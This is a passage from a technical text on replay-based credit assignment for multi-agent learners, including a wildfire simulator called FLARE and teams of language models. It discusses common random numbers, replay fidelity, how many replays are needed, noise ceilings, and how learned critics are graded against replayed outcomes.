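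Under the rules, one agent's action can also change the effect of another's. An aircraft cannot drop water on a target while a ground unit is within one cell of the target. If one of a crew's alternative actions moves it next to the target, the aircraft still chooses to drop, as recorded, but the drop fails. FLARE keeps the teammates' recorded choices but reapplies the rules in each version, so the effects of those choices can change. The failed drop then correctly counts against the crew's move.

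FLARE's agents choose actions from their current observation alone, but many other policies have a memory. Replaying an episode with those policies requires the saved histories, because without them the agents would resume in the middle of a fire with no memory of what had happened so far.

For each of an agent's 20 actions, Moghaddasi normally ran 16 replays to the end of the episode, which can last 100 steps. That is 320 replays for one agent at one moment and 2,560 for all eight agents. Whether 16 replays per action are enough depends on how noisy the returns are.

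### One step or the rest of the episode

The one-step replay behind Moghaddasi's difference reward takes much less computation, but it misses the later effects of suppression as well as movement. A fireline dug ahead of the fire gets no reward at that step if the flames have not reached it, even though it may stop them ten steps later.

In 256 cases, Moghaddasi removed an agent's suppression in three ways: by deleting only its effect, by having the agent make the same move without suppressing anything, and by having it stand still. The one-step credit was the same for all three. But standing still put the agent in a different place in 243 of the cases, and each of the two replacement actions changed the remaining water in 15. These differences did not affect the fire within that step, but they could affect it later, which a one-step replay misses.

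One-step credit in FLARE is also never negative, because treating a cell cannot increase burning in the same step. Over a whole episode, however, an action can do harm, for example by using the last of an aircraft's water just before a more important drop. The full replay is therefore the right reference for a score meant to cover the return, but it is much noisier because many more random events affect the result.

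### Giving every action the same luck

Step 6 of the procedure uses *common random numbers*, which means that all the compared replays receive the same random events. If the wind picks up in the replay where the crew digs, it also picks up in the one where the crew waits. Noise that affects both returns equally then cancels in the subtraction, as shared prediction errors do in a critic's credit. If each return has a variance of 100, the difference has a variance of 200 when the events are independent, but only 2 when shared events make the returns correlate at 0.99. The average difference stays the same, so the experiment still measures the same quantity.

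Moghaddasi compared shared and independent random draws for one-step credit, using an earlier version of FLARE's rules. At 32 saved moments, he calculated each agent's credit with 256 pairs of draws. The variance was 934 times larger with independent draws, so matching the precision of shared draws would take about 934 times as many replays. Independent draws also made 46.9% of the credits negative, which is impossible under the rules, while shared draws made none negative.

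Some of that advantage comes from cases where suppressing an agent changed nothing, because shared draws then give a credit of exactly zero every time. When suppression did change something, the ratio was still 677.

The benefit is probably smaller over a full episode. Once two versions of a fire have spread into different parts of the forest, the same random numbers affect different trees, and the returns become less alike. The benefit can also disappear early if the simulator draws one random number per burning cell, because putting out a single cell then shifts every later number to a different event. Assigning each number to a particular cell and time step avoids this.

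### Replacing one message in a team of language models

Restarting is sometimes easier for teams of language models. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that solve mathematics problems by writing messages. In the smallest team, a Reasoner writes a plan, and an Actor reads the problem and the plan, then writes the solution. The Actor's entire input is recorded text and a fixed template, so one can test another plan by replacing the original and running the Actor again.

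An agent could write too many possible messages to try them all, so Chen and colleagues sample a few alternatives from the agent's own policy and continue the episode several times from each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other sampled messages. Suppose four plans lead to correct answers in 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of their continuations. The other three plans average 41.7%, so the first plan's credit is 33.3 percentage points. Including the first plan in its own comparison would raise the average to 50% and reduce the plan's credit to 25 points.

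The agents only have to regenerate the messages after the replaced one. Testing two plans with four solutions each takes 10 messages, while eight complete runs would take 16.

Chen and colleagues call such credit exact if restarting from the record gives the same probabilities of later messages and rewards as restarting from the true complete state. "Exact" here means free of systematic error, since a finite number of continuations still leaves noise. They distinguish three situations:

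- *Recorded state.* The record contains everything that affects later events, including the results of tools, the contents of memory and the decisions about which agent acts next. A restart restores all of it.
- *Resampled state.* Something random is missing from the record, but the experiment can draw it again with the correct probabilities. The credit is still right on average, although it is noisier.
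- *Hidden state.* Something that affects later events is neither in the record nor drawn again correctly. The credit may then be wrong however many times one repeats the replay.

A replay can safely redraw a random value only if that value was still undecided at the point where the replay starts. *CREDO* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a hidden variable that belongs to the task. If a customer in a simulated conversation has had a fixed budget from the start, drawing a new budget for each replay changes the task. Hu also counts the clock and the number of remaining actions as part of the state. An agent with three actions left may fail, but succeed if the replay restores it with fifty.

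### Deleting a message measures something else

A cheaper approach is to delete a message and see how much worse the team does. This is a legitimate way to ask whether the team needs the agent, but it does not show how good that particular message was. If $Q(a)$ is the expected result after message $a$, $V$ the average over the messages the agent might write, and $Q(\varnothing)$ the result after no message, then

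$$Q(a) - Q(\varnothing) = \big[Q(a) - V\big] + \big[V - Q(\varnothing)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much better the message is than the agent's usual ones. The second is the value of having the agent write anything at all, and it is the same for every message at that point.

Suppose a planner is equally likely to write three plans, which lead to success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the success rate without a plan is 0.5. Deletion gives the plans credits of +0.4, +0.3 and +0.2. Compared with the planner's average, they are worth +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The worst plan looks useful under deletion because almost any plan is better than none. Deletion still ranks the plans correctly, but its credits can be misleading when compared across agents. If the team does about as well without its checker, an excellent message from the checker may get only +0.02, far below the +0.2 for the planner's worst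 plan.

Chen and colleagues proved that extra runs cannot remove this offset. They also estimated its size at the first message of a three-agent team, using 150 mathematics questions. In the 52 questions where the message strongly influenced the final answer and the sampled alternatives differed in value, the average offset was only +0.02, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from −0.08 to +0.19. In some cases the team seemed to do better without the message.

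Some of that spread is noise. The estimates for the 52 questions averaged 0.20 in absolute size, but with 16 runs on each side and a success rate of 50%, chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of about 0.14. The proof shows that the offset exists, but the experiment is weaker evidence of its typical size.

### Choosing what to put in its place

An unnatural substitute causes a similar problem. Deleting a plan or replacing it with nonsense gives the next agent an input it almost never receives in normal work. The team may then fail because the input is strange, and we learn little from the failure about the original plan. The method in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this the same way Chen and colleagues do, by drawing the substitute from the policy that wrote the original.

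*CausalFlow* (2026) gives a language model the failed step and feedback on the failure, and has it propose several corrections. The step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. This can be a good way to find a repair, but the agent itself might never have produced such a correction, so the result does not measure how its choice compared with the other actions it might realistically have taken.

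Taking the best of several attempts also favours lucky ones. Suppose a failed task succeeds in 20% of reruns, whatever happens at the step in question. With five corrections, at least one succeeds 67% of the time, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. A step that makes no difference would then usually be held responsible. Rerunning the task the same number of times with the original step would reveal this.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the alternative action must be chosen using only what the agent knew before acting, not the action it chose or the outcome. Otherwise, someone could pick a particularly bad alternative whenever the agent had made a poor choice, and the poor choice would receive positive credit. Any report of the credit also has to state the alternatives and the policy that finishes the episode, because changing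 either can change the credit.

### Checking the restart

It is easy to overlook something missing from a restart. The most direct check is to restore a moment, change nothing, and compare the continuation with the original run.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show why this check has to include the original run. They saved 24 moments in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed script. Five copies restored from the same moment always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data looked identical but left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed every difference.

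The final grade was still the same in all 24 cases because the script retried failed calls, so comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

A replay experiment that averages over many possible futures can use new random events instead of the original ones, as long as the new events have the right probabilities and all the compared actions share them. Reproducing the original run exactly is still a useful test, because if the replay differs from the original even with the same random events, that indicates the saved state is missing something.

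Whether a replay matches the original run also depends on what is compared. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of phone and web apps, and compared printed outputs, database changes and the final verdict. All three matched in 42 cases, or in 68 when the program reset its random number generator before each interaction. Most of the additional mismatches without the reset were only in printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. Ignoring printed text raised the matches to 66 without the reset and 70 with it.

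Even a pair of replays that passes all three checks can differ in ways that matter later. In one case, the app had issued the same login token 20 times in one reconstruction, but 20 different tokens in the other. Liu and Lu ran a short program that logged out with the current token and tried to create a playlist with the first one. The app created the playlist when the tokens were different, but refused when they were the same, because logging out had invalidated the only token.

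Some researchers return to a point in an episode by starting from the beginning and repeating the recorded actions. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports that this failed to recreate the original situation in 15 of 80 cases with phone-operating agents. For example, an app may list recently used items first, in an order that depends on earlier tasks the replay leaves out. For these 15 cases, the researchers rebuilt the situation by hand and saved a snapshot of the whole simulated phone.

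### Services outside the experiment

An agent may search the live web, send an email or make a payment, and restoring its text does not undo these actions. Changing only the text can even make the record wrong. If an agent deleted a file and someone replaces only its message with "I kept the file", the next agent reads about a file that no longer exists. The replay has to start before the deletion, with the file restored.

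Recorded results can replace the outside service's responses up to the changed action. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system that does this for teams of language models. When the restarted team makes a call, the system compares it with the recorded call. If the two match, the system returns the recorded result; otherwise it stops the replay. From the changed action on, the team makes real calls again.

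Those later calls remain a problem because a new message may lead to a search that nobody made before, which has no recorded result. A live search may give an answer that was not available on the original day. Meng and colleagues avoid this by searching a fixed local collection of documents, which always returns the same results. For files and services the experimenters control, *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes restoring a snapshot or repeating the earlier actions, and accepting the replay only if fingerprints of the restored state match. If a service can be neither copied nor reset, only the part of the episode that does not depend on it can be replayed reliably.

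### Feeding the text back in

Feeding a text record back into a language model does not quite reproduce the original computation, even when the record is complete. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, attributes the difference to rounding. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on how the program splits up the text and on what else it is processing at the time. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses.

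Matteson measured the effect on credit for single tokens, the words or word pieces a model writes one at a time. At points where the model was nearly undecided, he compared the success rate after the chosen token with the rate after the main alternative, usually running four continuations from each. He did this twice from the model's saved internal state and once after feeding the text back in.

In the main test, feeding the text back in changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 33.8% of cases, while repeating the measurement from the saved state changed it in 15.1%. The difference between these two rates was 14 to 28 percentage points across six test configurations. Most changes were to or from zero. In the main test, feeding the text back in switched only 3.9% of credits between positive and negative, compared with 1.1% for repeating the measurement from the saved state.

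Averaged over all cases, the credit shifted by −0.011, which is consistent with no shift. Rerunning text therefore seems adequate for averages over many decisions, but conclusions about a single token based on a few continuations are unreliable. Matteson also found that when the software always added numbers in the same order, all 395 cases gave identical results in all three measurements. He tested only grade-school mathematics problems and near-even choices, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

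The text may also change between requests. *Miles v0.1* (2026) notes that some programs for running agents rewrite the format of a tool call or leave out the model's earlier reasoning in the next request. An experiment should therefore save the exact input each model received rather than reconstruct it from a readable transcript.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) reports a larger test with agents that fix software bugs. For each restart, Gonuguntla opened a fresh copy of the environment and repeated the earlier commands. Of 11,702 commands, 99.99% returned the same success or error code as before. This is good evidence that the restarts worked, although matching codes don't prove that every file was the same.

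What happened after a restart was much less repeatable. Even with the same model continuing and nothing changed, one model took a different course in 90% to 96% of restarts and the other in 50% to 53%. This happened although both models always picked their most likely next token, which people often assume makes a run repeatable. A single rerun with a changed action would therefore often look different even if the change had no effect, so one has to compare it with reruns in which nothing changed.

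### When only logs are available

Many recorded episodes come from systems that nobody can restart, and pieces of other recordings are an unreliable substitute for a new run. Gonuguntla tested this substitution for a switch from one model to another in the middle of a task. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the old recording's remaining actions still applied before the new run took a different course. Predictions taken from the new model's own earlier runs were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. Five cases are few, but the problem is general because a recording describes situations that no longer arise once an earlier action has changed.

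Logs can still show the average effect of an action if the policy chose its actions partly at random. Each random choice then works like an assignment in an experiment. Suppose a crew waits with probability 0.2 at 1,000 recorded moments. It will wait about 200 times, and counting each of these cases five times makes them represent all 1,000. In general, the average return after action $b$ is

$$\hat Q(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_k=b]}{p_k(b)}\,R_k$$

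Here $a_k$ is the action at moment $k$, $p_k(b)$ is the probability of action $b$ at that moment, and $R_k$ is the return that followed. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a_k=b]$ is 1 if the agent took $b$ and 0 otherwise.

This works only if the log contains the probabilities the policy actually used and every action of interest had a chance of being chosen. FLARE's policies always take their most likely action when Moghaddasi evaluates them, so recordings of those evaluations would contain no alternatives to compare.

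If the probabilities are unknown, one has to estimate them and assume that the log includes every confounder. For example, a dispatcher might order crews to dig whenever she hears that a storm is coming. If the log leaves out what she heard, digging will seem to cause bad fires.

Changing one action requires only one such weight per moment, because the same policy continues afterwards. Evaluating a new policy over a whole episode requires multiplying the probability ratios of all its steps. If each ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, then after 50 steps about 70,000 recorded episodes carry as much information as one episode of the new policy. For language models, Gonuguntla notes that the old policy may almost never produce the messages the new one would write.

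None of this recovers what would have happened at one particular moment. Moghaddasi mentions methods meant to do so with a structural causal model, an explicit model of how actions and random events produce outcomes. These methods infer from the recording which random events occurred, then calculate the result of a different action under those same events.

The result of a replay depends on assumptions that the data may be unable to test. Suppose a dry cell catches fire with probability 0.3 and a wet one with probability 0.1, and a dry cell has just caught fire. One model uses the same random number whether the cell is dry or wet, and the cell burns if the number is below the relevant probability. The number must have been below 0.3, so wetting the cell would have saved it with probability 2/3. In another model, the wet cell gets its own independent random number, and wetting would have saved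 it with probability 0.9. Both models predict the same frequencies of fire for dry and wet cells, so no amount of data on those frequencies can show which is correct.

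## How many replays a trustworthy comparison needs

Replay credit is an estimate because it averages over a limited number of random futures. If two sets of replays from the same saved moments give different credits, no score can match both, and a poor match may come more from replay noise than from errors in the score. Grading a score therefore requires first checking how closely the sets of replays agree.

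### Standard error, signal and noise ceiling

Suppose researchers replay many moments from many fires to measure how many more cells the team saves when a crew digs than when it waits. The true gain varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 1 cell. In a single pair of replays, one for each action, random events add an error with a standard deviation of 4 cells. The researchers average 16 pairs at each moment.

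- The *standard error* is the typical error left in the average, here 4/√16 = 1 cell. Halving it takes four times as many replays.
- The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the spread of the true gains divided by the standard error, here also 1.
- *Split-half reliability* is the correlation between two halves of the data. The researchers calculate each moment's gain once from 8 of its pairs and once from the other 8, then correlate the two results across moments. If $S$ is the variance of the true gains and $N$ the noise variance of the full average, each half has a noise variance of $2N$, and the expected correlation is $S/(S+2N)$, or 0.33.
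- The *noise ceiling* is the correlation between two independent full sets of replays, $S/(S+N)$, or 0.5. One can measure it with a second set of 16 pairs or estimate it from the split-half correlation $r$ as $2r/(1+r)$.

| Pairs of replays | Standard error | Signal-to-noise ratio | Split-half reliability | Noise ceiling | Correlation of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
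| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The ceiling is a practical limit, and a learned score can exceed it. A learned score that correlates with the 16-pair credits at 0.5 matches those credits as well as a second set of 16 pairs would. A score equal to the true gain has no noise of its own, so its correlation would reach the square root of the ceiling, 0.71. Someone who expected a correlation near 1 would still consider that score mediocre.

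In practice $S$ is unknown, and the variance of the measured gains overestimates it because that variance also includes noise. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates $S$ from the covariance between gains measured in two independent blocks of replays. Noise in one block is unrelated to noise in the other, so this covariance equals $S$ on average. Individual estimates can be negative by chance, and the method keeps them. Replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

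### What a given number of replays buys

Chen and colleagues derived how noisy the credit of a message is when one compares it with other messages the same agent might have written. Let $n$ messages share $B$ replays equally, and let $s^2$ be the variance of the return after any one message. The message's own average rests on $B/n$ replays, so its variance is $s^2n/B$. The average of the other messages rests on $n-1$ times as many, so its variance is $s^2n/(B(n-1))$. The credit is the difference between these two averages, and its noise variance is their sum:

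$$\text{noise variance} = \frac{s^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

If a team succeeds half the time and each run counts as 1 or 0, then $s^2 = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. With four messages and 16 replays, the noise variance is 0.25 × 16 / (16 × 3) = 0.083, and the standard error is 0.29. A message that raises the success rate by 20 percentage points over its alternatives would be hard to distinguish from noise, because its effect is smaller than the standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 533 replays for this one decision.

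Comparing more messages with the same 16 replays raises the standard error of each credit, from 0.25 with two messages to 0.38 with eight. But two messages allow only one comparison, so the ranking with the smallest standard error may not be the most useful.

The formula assumes that the replays are independent and that the return has the same variance after every message. Using common random numbers multiplies the noise variance by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the alternatives' returns. At a correlation of 0.9, about 53 replays would give the same precision as 533 without common random numbers.

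Chen and colleagues tested the formula on six teams that make between 2 and 10 decisions per task. The measured noise variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted variance. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, but it matters when a fixed budget must cover every decision. Eight replays spread over five decisions average fewer than two each, so some decisions have too few replays to compare.

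### When the alternatives hardly differ

A low standard error helps little if the true differences are even smaller. Chen and colleagues measured split-half reliability at each team's first decision, with four messages and four replays per message. They ranked the messages once by the even-numbered replays and once by the odd-numbered ones, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. The noise variance in the table is for the average of four replays.

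| Team | Variance of true values, $S$ | Noise variance, $N$ | $S/(S+2N)$ | Measured reliability | Groups of messages used, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 326 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 163 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 316 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 333 |
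| Five-agent chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 328 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 346 |

From the two-agent to the ten-agent chain, the noise variance roughly doubles, while the variance of the true values falls to about a twenty-fifth of its size. The formula would give a reliability of 0.44 if only the noise variance had changed and 0.06 if only the variance of the true values had changed, so the drop in the variance of the true values explains most of the decline in reliability.

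The first agent in the ten-agent chain is a Reader that restates the problem. Later agents also receive the original problem, so the Reader's wording probably makes little difference. A message from a later solver might matter much more. The result of 0.01 is therefore not a general limit on measuring credit in large teams.

Chen and colleagues leave out any group in which either half gives all four messages the same value, because there is then no ranking to compare. This happens mostly with problems that the team always or never solves. The reliability of 0.46 for the two agents with two turns each therefore describes only a third of the groups (last column).

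For the two-agent chain, Chen and colleagues also measured a noise ceiling by comparing two independent sets of 16 replays per message. The message rankings from the two sets had an average correlation of 0.73. An estimate from only four replays per message agreed with one of these sets almost as well, with a correlation of 0.69.

The variances in the table would predict an ordinary correlation of about 0.93 between two sets of 16 replays. The figure is likely lower in part because additional replays break ties. The two large sets gave a ranking of the messages at 88 of 100 moments, compared with 65% of the groups in the split-half test, and the messages at the added moments are probably nearly equal and hard to rank. Measuring the ceiling at the planned number of replays is therefore safer than extrapolating it from a smaller set.

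The two sets must not share any replays. *ForkGRPO* (2026), a method for training language models on tasks such as grade-school mathematics, compares small samples of continuations with a reference of 32 to see whether both show the estimated chance of success moving in the same direction from one part of a solution to the next. The direction matched in 74.4% of cases with 2 continuations and in 94.8% with 16. But the small samples apparently come from the same 32 continuations. A sample of 16 drawn from the 32 would match the reference about 75% of the time even if every difference were pure noise, whereas two independent sets would match half the time.

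### Two independent banks of replays

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, ran a larger test of this kind in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks. The test used a single language model agent, so it concerns credit for the agent's successive actions rather than for teammates. Zhang took four moments from each of 43 episodes. At each of these 172 moments, Zhang replayed the agent's original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated this with new random seeds. The two collections, or banks, contain 27,520 continuations in total and took about 28 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

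An action's credit is its success rate minus the average success rate of the four alternatives. Zhang compared credits from the first bank, using 1 to 16 replays per action, with credits from all 16 replays in the second:

| Replays per action in the first bank | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
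| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

With more replays, the Pearson correlation tripled, while the rank correlation over all 172 moments rose only from 0.236 to 0.330. A few moments with large credits could produce this pattern. Suppose the credit is 0.5 at 10 of 200 moments and zero at the other 190, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.07. Two independent banks would then have a Pearson correlation of 0.71, because the same 10 large credits appear in both. Their rank correlation would be only 0.14, because the order of the other 190 moments is random.

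The ALFWorld data look somewhat like this example. Even with 16 replays per action, a cautious method gave 95% intervals for the credit that excluded zero at only 3 of the 172 moments. Half of the intervals were wider than 0.59, and credit can only range from −1 to 1.

Zhang set a minimum rank correlation of 0.5 before seeing the results. The measured correlation was lower, at 0.330, but its 95% interval runs from 0.134 to 0.517, so the true value could still be 0.5 or higher. The evidence that the two correlations differ is stronger, because the interval for their difference of 0.406 runs from 0.202 to 0.601 and excludes zero.

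The banks agreed better about the order of moments within an episode. Four moments form six pairs, which makes 258 pairs over the 43 episodes:

| Comparison of the two banks | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both put the same moment first | 103 |
| They put different moments first | 47 |
| One bank has a tie | 31 |
| Both banks have a tie | 77 |

The banks agreed on 69% of the 150 pairs without a tie, compared with 50% expected by chance. The median rank correlation within an episode was 0.600, with an interval from 0.316 to 0.800. But Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 episodes. In the other 14, all four moments had the same credit in at least one bank, which leaves the correlation undefined.

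The pooled 0.330 is the relevant figure for finding the most important moments across a whole collection of recordings, while the median of 0.600 is relevant for finding the decisive moment within a single episode. These replays support the second use better, though a third of the episodes yielded no result.

### Tiny credits in the wildfire simulator

FLARE's replays share their random events across all 20 actions, yet 16 replays per action did not show a clear signal. Moghaddasi divides the root mean square (the typical size) of the measured credit by the credit's standard error and calls the result the signal-to-noise ratio. This differs from the ratio defined earlier because the measured credit already contains noise. Pure noise gives a ratio of about 1, and a signal as large as the noise gives √2, or about 1.41. Measured credit that is "about as large as its noise" may therefore contain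 almost no signal.

He measured this ratio for four trained teams, using eight agents at each of eight moments, or 64 cases per team. Seven of the first eight moments were late in the episode, so he repeated the measurement at eight earlier ones:

| Replays per action | Moments | Size of measured credit / standard error | Cases where no action changed any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | First set, mostly late | 0.6–1.2 | 19–47 |
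| 16 | Earlier | 0.9–1.0 | 3–8 |
| 64 | First set, mostly late | 0.9–1.2 | 5–44 |
| 64 | Earlier | 1.1–1.4 | 0–6 |
| 256, one team only | Earlier | 2.0 | 4 |

Splitting the 16 replays into halves gave similarly poor results. The similarity between the two halves' credits was 0.002, 0.147, −0.449 and 0.104 for the four teams, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

Before the larger runs, Moghaddasi decided that the lower end of the ratio's 95% interval must be at least √2. With 256 replays per action, one team's ratio was 2.0, but the interval ran from 1.1 to 3.0, so it missed the threshold. The noise ceiling for a ratio $r$ is $1-1/r^2$, which is 0.75 at the measured ratio and 0.17 and 0.89 at the ends of the interval. That range is wide, even though the experiment needed 327,680 replays for a single team. Moghaddasi therefore left the order of each agent's actions unresolved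 and used the replays only to judge the size of the credit.

### Planning the replays

Researchers should base the required precision on the smallest difference that would matter, and write it down before looking at the results. They can estimate the variance of the returns from a small pilot, then use the formula above to calculate the number of replays. The plan should also state the lowest acceptable noise ceiling and what they will conclude if they miss it. If they instead keep adding replays until the credits agree with a learned score, some of that agreement will be luck. Without his threshold, Moghaddasi could easily have presented a ratio of 2.0 as good enough.

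*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, recommends repeating nominally identical replays and reporting how much the results vary. The repeats take little compute compared with the rest of the experiment, and readers can judge every later comparison against the measured variation.

The action that does best in a set of replays does so partly by luck, so researchers also need separate replays for choosing an action and for judging it. If four actions all succeed half the time and each gets 16 replays, the highest observed success rate will average about 63%, but new replays of that action would average 50%. Zhang therefore used the first bank of replays to choose replacement actions and the second to measure whether they helped.

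Two actions that seem clearly different in 8 replays can reverse their order in another 8. Moghaddasi split 16 replays into two halves, used one half to find pairs of actions that seemed clearly different, and checked their order in the other. He then swapped the halves and repeated the test. Only 3% to 7% of all possible pairs seemed clearly different in either half. Of those, 24% to 61% reversed order in the other half, depending on the team, while chance alone would reverse about half.

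Setting a threshold for "important" actions has the same weakness. Matteson selected tokens whose estimated credit was at least 0.5 in either direction, then repeated the measurement. The tokens selected both times made up between 63% and 96% of those selected at least once, depending on the model and settings. Both measurements used the same random seeds, so the results differed only because of rounding. With new seeds, the overlap would probably be smaller.

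Researchers should report how many ties and undefined cases they found. A tie in 16 replays doesn't prove that two actions are equally good. In FLARE, some cases that showed no differences with 16 replays did show them with 64. Researchers who drop ties should say that their result covers only the remaining cases. Breaking ties at random would keep the tied cases but add noise to the ranking.

To rank actions, it makes sense to run most replays from moments where the choice of action changes the outcome. Near the end of a fire, for example, there may be little left to save whichever action a crew takes. One can choose moments by a simple rule, such as taking the first half of the episode, or run a few pilot replays everywhere and continue where the outcomes differ most. The final estimate should then exclude the pilot replays, because using them to choose the moments means they will exaggerate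 the differences there. A small pilot may also miss an action that rarely matters but has a large effect when it does.

This selection limits what the researchers can claim. Suppose the pilot singles out 10 of 100 random moments, and a score ranks the actions correctly at those 10. The researchers can then say only that the score works where the pilot found a clear difference between actions. At the other 90 moments, the score might give a crew a large credit for a choice that changed nothing, and a viewer of the whole recording would see those numbers too. A smaller random sample of all moments can test for this. It needs fewer replays per action because it checks whether the score is far too large, not how it ranks nearly equal actions.

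## Grading learned scores against replayed outcomes

A learned credit score can be too large or too small, rank an agent's actions in the wrong order, make a harmful action look helpful, or give credit where no action made any difference. Each measure for comparing scores with replay credit detects some of these errors and misses others, so the choice of measure can determine whether a critic looks useful.

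### Five measures and what they miss

Suppose a crew has four equally likely actions, and enough replays have shown that their credits are 2, 0, −1 and −1 cells saved. Two critics score the same actions:

| | Dig | Spray | Retreat | Wait | Error / zero-credit baseline | Similarity | Rank correlation | Signs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay credit | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | | | | |
| Critic A | 20 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
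| Critic B | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 1 of 3 |

*Credit error* is the square root of the average squared gap between the score and the replay credit. Critic A's gaps are 18, 0, −9 and −9. Their squares average 121.5, so its credit error is 11.0. The *zero-credit baseline* is the credit error of a score that gives every action zero. Here it is √1.5, or 1.22. Critic A's error is 9 times the baseline and critic B's is 1.5 times, so both critics do worse than scoring every action zero.

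B is a much better critic than A by this measure. If the scores are read as cells saved, B's are wrong by up to 3 cells and A's by up to 18. But A is more useful for choosing an action, because it gives its highest score to digging, the best action, while B gives its highest score to spraying, which is worth nothing.

*Similarity after rescaling* ignores the overall size. It is the cosine similarity between the two sets of credits, which is 1 if one set is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. With $k$ for the size of the critic's credit relative to the replay credit and $\rho$ for the similarity, the error relative to the baseline is

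$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{baseline}} = \sqrt{1 + k^2 - 2k\rho}$$

For critic A, $k = 10$ and $\rho = 1$, which gives √81 = 9. For critic B, $k = 1$ and $\rho = -1/6$, which gives 1.5. The formula also shows that the zero baseline is hard to beat. A score has a smaller error than the baseline only if $k < 2\rho$, so a score of exactly the right size has a larger error if its similarity is below 0.5. Even with the best scaling, a score with a similarity of 0.4 removes only about 8% of the baseline error.

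*Rank agreement* measures only the order of the actions, so it counts a swap between two actions that differ by a hundredth of a cell as heavily as a swap between two that differ by ten cells. Similarity has the opposite weakness, because a few large credits can almost entirely determine it. Rank agreement is also undefined when all the actions are tied.

*Sign agreement* matters when a display colours helpful actions green and harmful ones red. It needs its own baseline, because if 70% of the true credits are negative, a score that is always negative gets 70% of the signs right.

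*False credit* is credit given when every action leads to the same result. The correct credits are then all zero, so rank and sign agreement omit these cases because there is no order or sign to compare. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a small single-agent task with a lucky route on which the last action has no effect on the reward. Of the methods tested, only the paper's proposed method and the advantage (the single-agent counterpart of COMA's credit) gave that action zero credit. A score that is zero everywhere also passes this test, so false credit must be used alongside the other measures.

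Every average also depends on how the actions are weighted. Moghaddasi weighted them by the agent's own policy, as COMA does. If a policy takes one action with probability 0.99, mistakes about the other 19 hardly affect the result, so he repeated the calculation with equal weights.

### Four critics in the wildfire simulator

Moghaddasi used these measures on four COMA-style critics trained in FLARE. They came from eight training runs, and he left out the other four because their policies had become stuck and stopped changing. Each critic received the full fire grid, the teammates' actions, the agent's identity and type, and details such as positions, water levels and timers.

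He tested each critic on the same 64 cases he had used to check replay noise, initially with 16 replays per action. The critics had learned from standardised rewards, so he first converted their predictions back to the simulator's units. Otherwise, differences in size could have come only from the units.

The table expresses the results as burned cells on the 4,096-cell map:

| Critic | R-squared | Error in predicted return | Error in credit | Error of zero credit | Ratio of the last two |
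|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 48 | 5.2 | 0.59 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 65 | 7.3 | 0.49 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 48 | 4.6 | 0.29 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 55 | 8.5 | 0.70 | 12.2 |

In the replays, one agent's choice at one moment typically changed the outcome by less than a cell, so a baseline that assigns zero credit to every choice is typically wrong by less than a cell. The critics' credit was typically wrong by five to nine cells. All four critics did worse than the baseline, and the 95% interval for the difference in squared error excluded zero for each.

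The table shows why a value function can fit the returns well and still assign wrong credit. The subtraction removed about 84% to 90% of the error in the predicted return, presumably because that error affected all of an agent's actions alike. The remaining error was still about ten times larger than the credit the subtraction was supposed to measure.

Ten critics trained under an earlier version of FLARE's rules also had larger errors than assigning zero credit would, whether Moghaddasi weighted the actions by the policy or equally. Their R-squared values were as high as 0.97.

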